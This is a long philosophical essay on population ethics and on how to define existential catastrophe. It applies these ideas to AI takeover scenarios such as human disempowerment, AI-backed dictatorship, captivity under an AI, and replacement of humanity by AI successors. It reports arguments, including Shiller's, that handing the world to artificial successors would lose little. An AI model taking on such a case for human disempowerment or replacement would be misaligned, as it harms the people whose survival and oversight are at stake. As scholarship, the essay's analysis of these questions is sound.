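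John Broome has shown that simple neutrality about adding happy people also leads to a contradiction. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a well-being of 5, or the same child with a well-being of 8. If adding a happy child always leaves the world exactly as good as before, both outcomes with the child are as good as having no child, and therefore as good as each other, even though the child is better off at 8. Roberts avoids the contradiction by restricting neutrality to cases where no available alternative would be better for the added person.

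McMahan acknowledges that his view has its own difficulty. If we have only a weak reason to create happy people, our reason to prevent extinction is also weaker than many of us believe. If the reason is strong, people will often have a duty to have children, which few would accept.

A couple might have almost no duty to have a child even though humanity has a very strong reason to survive, because so many future lives are at stake. Suppose a new happy life counts for a thousandth as much as saving an existing person. Sagan's 500 trillion future lives would still count for as much as saving 500 billion existing people, more than 60 times the present population. Roberts rejects this kind of trade-off. She asks whether someone who leaves one kitten to suffer could make up for it by creating twenty happy ones, and thinks no number would be enough. Her example is persuasive about mistreating a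 particular animal, but that may be because abandoning a kitten wrongs it, even if the world as a whole gets better.

### Adding up the value of lives

Even if each happy life adds value, the total might not grow in proportion to the number of lives. Beckstead asks in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* whether further periods of human flourishing become less valuable as humanity has more of them. If they do, losing the ten-millionth good century may matter much less than losing the next one.

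Simple addition also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose ten billion people each have a well-being of 100, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, have a total of two trillion. On the total view, the larger population is better. The same is true however good the lives in the smaller population are, as long as the larger population is big enough. Many people find this impossible to believe.

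Critical-level theories avoid this result by subtracting a fixed level from each person's well-being before adding up the total. If the level is 5, the smaller population scores 95 × 10 billion, or 950 billion, and the larger one scores −4 × 2 trillion, or −8 trillion. But a life at level 3, which is worth living, then makes the world worse. Adding a thousand such people scores −2,000, while adding ten people in agony at −100 scores −1,050, so creating the ten in agony would be the better choice. This looks at least as hard to accept as the conclusion the theories were meant to avoid.

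The average view instead ranks outcomes by average well-being. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider ten billion people with a well-being of 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or add new people at 1.5. Adding people is better on the total view if there are enough of them, but raising everyone to 2 is always better on the average view, because the average would stay below 1.5 however many people we added. Extinction therefore seems much less important on the average view.

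But this comparison leaves out everyone else who has ever lived, including animals. Suppose a quadrillion creatures with an average well-being of 0 exist whatever we do. Raising the ten billion people from 1 to 2 then increases the average from about 0.00001 to 0.00002. Adding a trillion people at 1.5 instead increases it to about 0.0015, so adding people is much better even on the average view.

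The general result follows from a short calculation. If N creatures have an average well-being of m, and we add n people with a well-being of w, the average changes by

n(w − m) / (N + n).

When N is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − m) / N. Doubling the number of new people then nearly doubles the gain, as in a critical-level theory whose level is m. Tarsney and Thomas prove that average theories converge on critical-level ones as the background population grows. Several egalitarian theories also converge on theories that add up well-being but give more weight to the worse off.

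They argue that the real background population is large enough for this to matter, since at any time the Earth has quintillions of insects and other animals. Some people doubt that insects have any well-being, but there are also trillions of vertebrates. If the future population eventually exceeds the background, the average stops rising in proportion to the number of people added. By then, though, the gain is far greater than any we could get from improving ten billion lives.

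Whether human survival raises or lowers average well-being depends on how well the background creatures live. If many animals have miserable lives, the average is low and most human lives raise it. If the universe is full of blissful aliens, human survival might lower it. The result also applies only to theories that consider how many people live at each level of well-being and ignore who they are. Some people reject the total view because they think those who never exist lose nothing, and the result gives them no reason to change their minds.

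### Would the future be good?

Parfit was unsure whether the happiness in human history outweighed the suffering. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, recounts Parfit's tentative answer that our descendants might make the future very good, and notes that "might" is much weaker than "will". David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over any life that contains pain, and no disadvantage. Few people accept this, since it implies that it would be better never to exist than to live a wonderful life with a single headache.

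A defender of the total view can reject Benatar's argument and still worry about suffering. Suppose the future will be either very good or very bad, and the bad future would be ten times as bad as the good one is good. Survival then has positive expected value only if the chance of the good future is above 10/11 (about 91%). If the two futures are equally extreme, the chance only has to exceed 50%. A larger future population would make the good future better and the bad future worse. Premise 1 therefore makes extinction a great loss only if premise 2 is also likely to be true.

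If our only aim should be to minimise suffering, as negative utilitarianism holds, killing everyone painlessly would seem to achieve it. Critics treat this as a decisive objection to the view. The philosopher Simon Knutsson replies that other forms of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, face objections at least as persuasive. The total view has a similar problem, because it can favour killing everyone if happier beings will take their place.

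### The six cases

On the total view, sudden extinction is a catastrophe mainly because it prevents the lives that would have followed. If conscious AIs with very good lives replace humanity in large enough numbers, total wellbeing may be higher than it would have been under human control. The eight billion deaths still count, but the wellbeing of a vast number of successors could outweigh them.

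Comfortable captivity is much better than sudden extinction, since people go on living and enjoying their lives. How much of the possible future captivity preserves depends on what the AI does elsewhere. If the AI keeps ten billion people on Earth and fills the rest of the supercluster with machines that feel nothing, the captives make up only one ten-trillionth of the biological human population that Bostrom estimates the supercluster could support. If the AI also creates enormous numbers of happy beings, the total view favours captivity over a free but smaller civilization.

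On this view, an AI-backed dictatorship could be very good or worse than extinction. Rulers who settled the galaxy with contented subjects would produce a huge amount of well-being. If their subjects' lives were worse than never existing, each new settlement would add to the harm. The benevolent guardian would be a good outcome if people lived good lives under its protection, especially if it prevented extinction and helped them spread.

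In the modest future, where humanity stays on Earth, nobody dies early or suffers under a ruler, and extinction may be millions of years away. If Sagan's figures are right, 500 trillion people could live this way. But if humanity could safely settle ten trillion stars, with ten billion people per star, it would give up almost all the lives that could have been lived by staying on Earth. On the total view, the difference in value between the modest future and a settled supercluster would then be far larger than that between extinction and the modest future.

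## Loss of value: falling short of what the future could have been worth

The total view measures the future by well-being alone, but a value-based account can also count things like justice or wild nature. On either view, a catastrophe leaves the future worth much less than it could have been. "Could have been" is vague, and defining it in different ways leads to different verdicts on important cases.

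### Four definitions

Greaves considers four definitions of existential catastrophe: extinction, loss of value, loss of expected value, and loss of potential.

Humanity will die out eventually, because the universe will one day run out of usable energy, so only an early extinction could be a catastrophe. Our descendants could also evolve into a new species or leave the Earth without that being a disaster in itself. Greaves therefore narrows the definition of existential catastrophe from extinction to the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This definition still leaves out a permanent dictatorship, or a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilization.

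A broader definition covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves says that a large fraction could mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. Measuring the fraction requires a zero point, for which she uses the value the world would have if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct.

Under this definition, an event is judged by what it actually leads to, however unlikely that outcome was. Suppose a woman helps a stranger across the road. The small delay affects which child he later conceives, and a century later one of his descendants sets up a permanent tyranny. Her help brought about the loss of value, so her help counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange, though not clearly wrong.

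The expected-value definition described earlier depends instead on probabilities. As far as anyone could tell, helping the stranger was as likely to prevent a tyranny as to cause one, so it left expected value unchanged.

Bostrom and Ord rely on potential instead, and Greaves objects to both measures of it that Ord mentions. If potential is the value of the best future still open to humanity, it may never fall, because perhaps no future ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put everyone back, atom by atom. We could ignore such remote possibilities only by taking probabilities into account, which leads back to expected value. The other measure is based on the best policy humanity could follow, but many catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because we don't expect humanity to follow that policy.

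### A takeover with a way out

An example with numbers shows how far the definitions diverge. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, life under a lasting dictatorship 20, and extinction 0. Humanity has an 80% chance of flourishing and a 20% chance of extinction, so the expected value of its future is 80. A dictator then uses AI to take over the world. As in one of Greaves's cases, his regime will probably last as long as humanity does, but people have a 1% chance of overthrowing it. If they succeed, they flourish. Expected value falls to

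0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8.

Suppose also that humanity would in fact have flourished without the takeover. The table applies each definition, with a threshold of 50%.

| What the event has to cause | Is the takeover a catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Premature extinction | No, since humanity survives |
| Loss of value, if the regime lasts | Yes, value falls from 100 to 20 |
| Loss of value, if the regime soon falls | No, since almost nothing is lost |
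| Loss of expected value | Yes, it falls by 74%, from 80 to 20.8 |
| Loss of the best reachable future | No, a future worth 100 remains possible |
| Loss of value under the best policy | No, since the rulers could step down |

With a threshold of 90%, the takeover would not count as an existential catastrophe under any of these definitions. The choice of threshold therefore matters as much as the choice of definition, and the account provides no basis for choosing a threshold.

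Carlsmith avoids the problem in the last two rows by asking how civilization could *realistically* develop. A dictator's voluntary resignation is possible but not realistic. But "realistically" seems to bring in probability again, and Carlsmith points out a problem with defining existential catastrophe by expected value. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future might fall enormously. The discovery would then count as an existential catastrophe, although it changed only what people believed.

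Greaves discusses a similar case about a secret dictatorship. The subjects hope to overthrow their rulers, but only the rulers' inner circle knows that AI has made this impossible. Suppose the subjects reasonably put their chance of success at 90%. With the values above, they expect a future worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20, or 92. If they learn the truth, the expected value falls to 20. Yet the catastrophe seems to be the takeover, not the subjects' discovery that they can't reverse it.

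Her solution is to ask what the discovery would cause, rather than what it would be evidence for. Finding proof that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 10% for this calculation. This method comes from decision theory, and philosophers call it counterfactual imaging. It also deals with Carlsmith's example, because learning that the universe is small doesn't change its size.

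Greaves also thinks it may help to require that the loss be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could lower expected value as much as extinction would, but humanity's prospects afterwards would be as good as before. Requiring permanence excludes this case, which makes the definition more useful for discussing realistic risks. It also means that an event can be as bad as an existential catastrophe without counting as one.

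### What should we compare the future with?

Whether something is a loss depends on the baseline. Suppose the best future humanity could reach is worth 100, the future people can currently expect is worth 40, and a future just like the present would be worth 5. If an AI then permanently fixes the world at 10, humanity has lost 90% of the value of the best future and 75% of the value of the expected one, but its future is still twice as good as one just like the present.

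If loss is measured against today's world, a future that permanently preserves serious injustices can count as no loss. Suppose people in 1700 had permanently locked in a slightly improved version of their own society. Slavery might have continued forever, yet measured against the world of 1700, nothing would have been lost. Measuring against the best possible future avoids this problem, but then nearly every realistic outcome involves a large loss, including many that people would celebrate.

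Measuring loss against the expected future falls between these extremes, but the result depends on how good humanity's prospects already were. Suppose reckless AI development has already cut the chance of a future worth 100 to 2%, and the only alternative is extinction. An event that then cuts the chance to 0.5% destroys three-quarters of the remaining expected value, so it counts as a catastrophe even though expected value falls by only 1.5.

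The fraction of expected value lost is also misleading if good and bad prospects nearly cancel out. If a future worth 100 and one worth −98 are equally likely, the expected value is 1, so a loss of only 0.6 would count as losing most of it. Greaves avoids this problem by assuming that extinction would be enormously bad, and she accepts that people who disagree would need another measure.

AI researchers face a version of the same problem when they assess an agent, an AI system that acts on its own. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to the common practice of comparing an agent with the best possible one. This comparison can't distinguish an agent that does harm from one that helps less than it could have. They also reject comparison with the worst possible agent, since the usual worry is that an AI will have goals unrelated to ours,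 not that it will be malicious. People who cut down a rainforest do terrible harm to the animals in it, but much less than if they had set out to torture them.

They propose two reference points instead. The baseline value B is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value O is what they would get if events had no connection with what they want. An outcome with value V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

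V ≤ B − η(B − O).

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a toy world in which the state of affairs is a position on a 48-by-48 grid. People want to be near one point and far from another. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good position people already hold and 3.7 from the progress they would still make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to people's wishes is as likely to pass near the bad point as near the good one. An outcome is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.5 if its value is 3.9 or less. A clumsy robot that broke a vase and left the value at 7.7 would do harm, but the loss would be only about 1% of the drop from 7.8 to 0. An agent that raised the value above 7.8 but not to the maximum would do no harm, though it would fall short of the best possible outcome.

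Their other example is the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. If a random arrangement of blocks replaced a city that someone had spent years building, it would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks, and all that work would be gone. But it would also be very unlikely to contain the structures the builder hates most, which a malicious agent might build.

Because the baseline includes future progress, an AI that froze the world at its present level would count as harmful under this method if people would otherwise have improved it. But the baseline also includes any disasters that would have happened without AI. If humanity would otherwise have destroyed itself in a nuclear war, an AI that set up a lasting dictatorship might count as beneficial. The method measures the harm an agent does, so it is a poor guide to how much of the future's possible value remains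 out of reach.

### The argument that most good futures fall far short

The philosopher William MacAskill examines that missing value in a series of essays, *Better Futures* (2025). In one of them, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that even most futures we would call wonderful would miss most of the value humanity could achieve.

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a future as half as good as the best feasible future if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between that future and near-term extinction. The best feasible future is, roughly, one that goes better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. They call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half of that value, and a *eutopia* if it has at least 90%.

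MacAskill and Moorhouse then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. On a view they call *easygoing liberalism*, material abundance and personal freedom are basically enough, so this future is at least mostly great. They think it may be far from mostly great. They admit this is hard to believe, since it would mean that a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

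MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their argument by observing that a single moral mistake can ruin much of a society's value without most people noticing. For most of the time since farming began, people lived in societies with practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Today tens of billions of farm animals live miserable lives each year. They think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being.

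Future mistakes could be just as hard to see, and no choice is safe on every reasonable view of what matters. Suppose people own conscious digital minds as they now own software. Every human might be happy and free while most minds were property. Giving digital minds full voting rights could also be a mistake, if they soon outnumbered humans and human values have some special importance. Or a civilization might fill itself with blissful beings that have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. That future might be nearly perfect if only pleasure matters, but almost worthless if a good life also needs those other things.

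MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be like a product of several factors, so that one low factor makes the total low. If four factors score 1 and a fifth scores 0.1, the average is 0.82 but the product is 0.1. They compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03. The best feasible future scores about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that.

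The model may understate the chance of a great future. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably be wiser about other things too, so the factors are unlikely to be independent. Some may also add rather than multiply. A world that treated everyone justly but had little art would still seem to have most of what matters. Depression spoils the enjoyment of everything else, but not every moral flaw has that effect, so the comparison doesn't always hold.

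### Could value have a limit?

On a *linear* view, twice as many resources used equally well produce twice as much value. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of galaxies humanity could eventually affect at 20 billion, so a perfect civilization confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value if nobody made good use of the rest. Spreading everywhere would not be enough either, because the best uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than ordinary ones. They quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures. If such differences are common, a future can be mostly great only if it uses most of its resources in almost exactly the best way.

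An easygoing liberal can reply that value has an upper limit and that a common-sense utopia already comes close to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that this depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many alien civilizations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total, and over such a small range even a curve that levels off is almost a straight line. In practice, the view then behaves like a linear one, much as the average view behaves like a critical-level theory when the background population is large.

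The limit might instead apply only to the value that humanity adds. We then have to decide how to combine good and bad things. Suppose good things can add at most 100 and bad things can subtract at most 100, and that one star system's worth of resources devoted to either gets more than halfway to its limit. If a civilization spanning 10²² star systems devoted one system's worth of resources to bad things and the rest to good things, it would score almost 100 for the good and below −50 for the bad. Its total would be less than 50, so it would not be mostly great.

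We could also subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this can make a mostly great future easy to reach, but they find the implications too strange to believe. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, the future would be worth no more than extinction, and adding one happy star system would make it mostly great.

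It is strange, but so is the conclusion that a perfect galaxy would be almost worthless compared with what might have been. Every formula MacAskill and Moorhouse consider has a consequence that most people would reject. An easygoing liberal could reasonably trust her judgment about the common-sense utopia more than any of these formulas. She could also deny that futures always have exact values. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly prefer to treat existential catastrophe as a family of different outcomes rather than a single scale of damage, because survival, civilization's capacities and human agency are different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly set aside views on which some futures cannot be ranked against each other, though they don't call such views unreasonable.

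For someone unsure which view is right, the average value of a future depends on how she compares the views. Suppose she divides her confidence equally among three views, which rate a common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. The simple average is about 0.53, which makes that future mostly great on balance, but it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on each view. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fairer ways of comparing the views give more weight to the linear view, the one with the 0.0001 rating. They test several methods on a choice between a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, and a bold plan, with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious plan is far better on one method, the two are nearly equal on another, and the bold plan is far better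 on a third.

Even if few possible futures are near-best, humanity might still reach one. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet people build aeroplanes all the time because they aim to. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that we would have to aim for a near-best future, because freedom and abundance alone are unlikely to produce one. MacAskill concludes that improving the futures in which humanity survives may be about as urgent as preventing extinction.

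### Applying the account to the six cases

Greaves sets the value of extinction at zero, so sudden extinction destroys all the value of humanity's future. Replacement by flourishing successors need not be a catastrophe on her definition, because intelligent and sentient life from Earth continues. She says even a takeover by machines that feel nothing might not be one, if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives. Both outcomes could still be catastrophes if part of the future's value depends on its being human.

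Whether comfortable captivity would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI does with the future. Carlsmith's argument includes a separate premise that permanent and unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and he gives it a probability of 95%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that disempowerment can mean several things, many of which could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Whether an AI-backed dictatorship would be a catastrophe could also depend on what its rulers build. A benevolent guardian might guide humanity to a near-best future. But if it permanently secured a common-sense utopia because people wanted one, it might lock in the loss of most possible value.

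On a linear view, the modest future lacks almost all the value that was possible, although nobody kills or oppresses the people in it. Whether this is a catastrophe on Greaves's definition depends on how it comes about. She suggests that never settling space may not be an event, and therefore not a catastrophe, even if settlement would have been an enormous improvement. But an event that made settlement much less likely could be a catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of settling the galaxy, and a settled galaxy would be worth a billion times as much as the modest future. If a world government irrevocably bans space travel, the ban immediately removes more than 99.99% of expected value. If people never get round to leaving, the same value goes unrealised without any catastrophe. Someone who cares only about how much value the future contains has no reason to consider either case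 worse.

Many people will think an account that treats such a peaceful world as a disaster must be wrong. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, an essay critical of MacAskill's work, traces this kind of account to the utilitarian idea that the right response to value is to maximise it. There are other ways to respond. A woman who loves her two children doesn't fail to appreciate children by not having ten, and people can cherish life on Earth without wanting as much life as possible.

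In his series, MacAskill does not require anyone to maximise value. He says that he is concerned with which outcomes are better, and that people may have other duties, including to those alive now. One can agree that a settled galaxy would be better than the modest future without thinking that anyone must bring it about. This answers the charge that his account would force people into space, but it does not explain why we should call staying at home a catastrophe, a word that suggests something terrible has happened. Marklund and colleagues' distinction helps here, because a world can fall far short of the best without being worse than it would otherwise have been.

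The comparison with the past further supports the account. If people in 1700 had locked in their own society, many of them might have been content with it, but the lock-in would still have been a catastrophe because of slavery. The modest future could contain similar wrongs that its citizens don't recognise, such as the mistreatment of animals. But unlike slaves and farm animals, the people who would have lived around other stars never exist to be harmed. If the modest future contained no hidden wrongs, only its small size would count against it, and anyone who doubts that a life never lived is a loss can deny that this future is a catastrophe.

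## Human survival, culture and the question of AI successors

Billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them painfully and too young. Mogensen suggests that the key difference from extinction is that others will outlive them, and asks why that matters. On the total view, it matters because later generations can have good lives. The philosopher Owen Clifton objects that a large enough dystopia may contain more happiness than a utopia, yet only losing the utopia would be terrible. Other philosophers have looked for reasons to want humanity to survive that don't depend on the amount of happiness.

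### Projects that need a future

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "the afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would feel what Scheffler calls "profound dismay", even though they would not be there to see it, and without first adding up the joy and suffering it would prevent. He infers that, besides caring about their own experiences and about bringing about the best consequences, people want particular people, institutions and ways of life to last. In his view, valuing something comes close to wanting it to continue.

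The asteroid would also change what people do in the meantime. Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be many decades away, so the asteroid makes it much less likely that anyone will ever find one. Even a cure found tomorrow would help people for only a short time. Researchers might well lose their motivation, and so might people who reform institutions, protect the environment or put up buildings.

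The violent deaths of friends and children could explain the dismay, so Scheffler also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile but nobody dies early. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quotes James's description of the "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise" that follows. People in the novel lose interest even in food, sex and nature. James's account is a novelist's guess, and Scheffler admits that his own claims about how people would react are also conjectures.

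Even if the conjectures are right, they show that living people depend on later generations, not that the absence of those generations is bad in itself. A cancer researcher's work would fail if everyone died, even if she had no warning and never lost motivation. But that is a loss to her and to others with similar projects, and some generation will have to be the last anyway.

In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler gives four kinds of reason to care about humanity's future. The value of our own activities depends on it, we love humanity, we value things like singing and friendship that would vanish with humanity, and we and later generations depend on each other. Greaves, reviewing the book, objects that the appeals to love and to valuing describe how people already feel, so someone who wonders why she should worry about future generations could equally wonder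 why she should love humanity. Greaves finds the first reason "somewhat grotesque" if it is a matter of self-interest, because quadrillions of lives are at stake and part of her reason for protecting them would be that she feels better about her own life as she cycles to work.

Scheffler rejects that reading. He says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they matter to us, and that this interest isn't the only reason they matter to us. Greaves answers that the appeal to interest then adds nothing new, because it rests on the importance future people already had.

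*Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018), by the philosopher Travis Timmerman, distinguishes how people would react to the news that humanity would end from how they should react. Cancer research might lose its point, but people could still make music, look after the sick and enjoy each other's company. If enough worthwhile projects remained, the last generation's lives could be as good as ours, even if it were fitting to lament that nobody would follow them.

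### Humanity as something worth keeping

If humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it produces, that directly answers Greaves's question of why anyone should love humanity. Frick (2017) explores this view in *On the survival of humanity* and contrasts it with the aim of maximising the number of happy lives. The right response to something with final value is often to sustain it. For example, people who value the giant panda want the species to survive, but they don't want as many pandas as possible.

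This fits several common judgments that the total view has trouble with. A couple who decide against having a child do nothing wrong, because humanity will survive without their child. A modest future in which people never leave the Earth is not a disaster. The death of the last 1% of people is far worse than the death of any earlier 1%, because it ends something irreplaceable.

But mere survival is a low standard. An AI that kept ten thousand people in a reserve would have sustained humanity, as a zoo can sustain a species, so comfortable captivity would preserve all the value of humanity's survival. Defenders of this value could claim that humanity survives only when people govern themselves or create things of their own, but they would then have to explain which features of humanity make it valuable.

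Frick leaves open what would count as the survival of humanity. *‘Humanity’*, an essay on this question, observes that people who define humanity often put their reasons for valuing it into the definition. When pressed, few people mean simply all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporation, which exists independently of its members and can carry on after replacing its whole staff. If humanity is like that, it is not obvious that every future member has to be human.

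### Unfinished projects

Humanity's final value gives people a reason to preserve it, but not to make progress towards any goal. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who denied that we have reason to create happy people, still thought in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, with long-term endeavours incomplete. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops this remark into a theory that distinguishes the value of continuing something from the value of making progress towards a goal. Art has no end goal, so one can want people to continue it but not to complete it. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and it would be bad if extinction ended the attempt.

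Knutzen argues that the value of this progress is separate from welfare. He thinks it would be worthwhile for people to find a unified theory of the physical forces even if it made nobody happier. He also compares a long future with little cultural progress to a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the long future contains more total welfare, but Knutzen thinks the shorter one would be more meaningful and that this is a reason to choose it.

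A critic may compare such progress to a chain of lights that people hold up across a continent. It would look beautiful from space, but it would be pointless if nobody ever saw it or enjoyed taking part. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but he replies that science differs from the lights because people take part in it for good reasons and find meaning in it. He adds that anyone who insists that progress without extra welfare is pointless has assumed that only welfare counts. This seems fair, although it leaves open how much weight the progress should get.

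Knutzen admits that, on this theory, extinction would not be bad in this respect if humanity had never begun any such projects or had finished them all. Superintelligence makes the second possibility more likely. If an AI completed all of science within a few decades, this reason for human survival would weaken just when humans had become least able to protect themselves.

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) thinks Knutzen could avoid that result. Knutzen draws on Susan Wolf's account of meaning in life, which requires a person to be actively engaged in worthwhile projects she cares about. For Wolf, these projects include making art and helping others, which never end. A person without such a project also has a reason to find one. If the same holds for humanity, we have a reason to survive even after science is finished, and would have had one even if we had never begun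 it.

Masny's version also drops Knutzen's claim that history matters in itself. Suppose billions of people complete science in fifty years in one future, and the same number complete it over five thousand years in another, with a hundredth as many working at any one time. Masny thinks the two futures are about equally meaningful. On his version, extinction is bad because it prevents a meaningful future, much as it is bad on the total view because it prevents a happy one. This makes the theory more plausible but less distinctive.

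### Debts to the past and a place in the universe

Ord gives two more reasons in *The Precipice*. People alive now inherited their languages, knowledge and institutions from thousands of earlier generations. They can't repay the dead, but they can protect the inheritance and pass it on. A generation that let humanity die out would fail its ancestors as well as its descendants. The second reason is that humanity has past wrongs to put right and can do so only if it survives.

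Gratitude does not obviously require this. A woman can be grateful to her parents and still decide to have no children, and if everyone decided the same, it is hard to say when they would have become ungrateful. Knutzen doubts that past wrongs give us a reason to continue humanity either. In his view, they give us reason to make amends only if humanity continues. Similarly, he argues that feeding everyone may be more urgent than searching for life on other planets, but only the search could be a reason for humanity to go on existing.

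The other reason is that, if there is no other intelligent life, humans may be the only beings who can ever act for moral reasons or understand the world around them, and their extinction would remove these abilities from the universe. But this makes the badness of our extinction depend heavily on what lives in other galaxies, which is odd. If astronomers found a wise civilization a billion light years away, few people would conclude that human extinction mattered much less.

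Rarity also matters only if the rare thing is valuable. Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction is bad. If it does, or if the value of moral agency does, that value need not belong to humans alone, and an AI that reasoned and acted morally might preserve it.

### What successors could inherit

The word "extinction" obscures this possibility because it has more than one meaning. In an essay for Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, from *final extinction*, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who wants to avoid only final extinction could say that they oppose human extinction and still welcome the end of the species if something else took over.

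In the flourishing successors case, there is terminal extinction without final extinction. The successors might study human physics and play human music, or they might have no interest in anything humans cared about. The table compares these two versions.

| Reason to want humanity to survive | Successors who continue human culture | Successors with other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Our projects need people after us | Some projects survive, such as physics, but cancer research loses its purpose | Most projects fail |
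| Humanity has final value | Lost if humanity is a species, perhaps not if it is a culture | Lost |
| Important projects are unfinished | Successors may finish them | Lost, unless they happen to share our goals |
| We owe it to the past | The inheritance survives, but the heirs' makers murdered the previous owners | Lost |
| We may be the only moral agents | Kept if the successors act for moral reasons | Kept if the successors act for moral reasons |

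On the total view, by contrast, the two columns are equally good if the successors are equally happy. Knutzen's answer is less certain than the table suggests. He compares science to a relay race, in which every runner on the team shares in the victory. AIs that kill humans and take over science don't seem to be on the team, even if they finish the race. But Knutzen also says it would be narcissistic to care mainly about our own contribution. If the important thing is that somebody understands nature, it may not matter much whether humans or AIs do.

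The order changes when humans survive. In comfortable captivity, the species continues and people have descendants to work for, but the AI may have taken over every project worth finishing. In the modest future, humanity and its traditions continue, but science may remain incomplete because people never attempt anything larger. Someone who cares most about progress could therefore prefer gifted AI successors to contented humans, while someone who values humanity itself would find that a terrible exchange.

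### The argument that replacement loses little

The idea of AI as humanity's offspring goes back at least to *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended it on moral grounds in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that we have strong reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. Because artificial creatures might have much better lives than humans, he concludes that we should arrange our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. This argument does not support a massacre, because the sacrifice would not be small.

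To conclude that replacement would lose little, one needs four premises:

1. The successors would be conscious.
2. Their lives would go well for them.
3. What they did with the future would be worth doing.
4. It would not matter that they weren't human.

The flourishing successors case assumes the first two premises, but anyone who defends a real handover has to establish them. If someone gives each of the first three premises an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, before she considers the fourth.

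In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout a system. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this and suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. An AI's descriptions of its own experience are weak evidence of consciousness, because developers train these systems on text in which people describe their own.

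Competition may not favour conscious systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an economy with astonishing technology and nobody who could enjoy it, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. If humanity handed over to unconscious machines by mistake, the loss would be as great as in sudden extinction, even though the machines might build telescopes and write poems.

**Welfare.** A conscious AI could still be miserable, and it is unclear what would make its life good. If a good life consists of pleasure, an AI that enjoys nothing gains nothing from achieving its goals. If a good life consists of getting what one wants, an AI that wants to make paperclips and succeeds has a very good life. On views that also require friendship or knowledge, its life may be poor even if it is satisfied. Developers would have practical reasons to build AIs that work hard and don't complain,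 but such AIs might not be content.

**Worthwhile aims.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, disputes the third premise in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are derived in detail from human values. Those values have many parts, and losing just one can be enough to ruin the future. His best-known example is boredom. A powerful mind with all our other values but no boredom might work out which experience is best and repeat it forever, across the whole galaxy. Everyone in that future could be ecstatic, but most people today would still think something had gone badly wrong.

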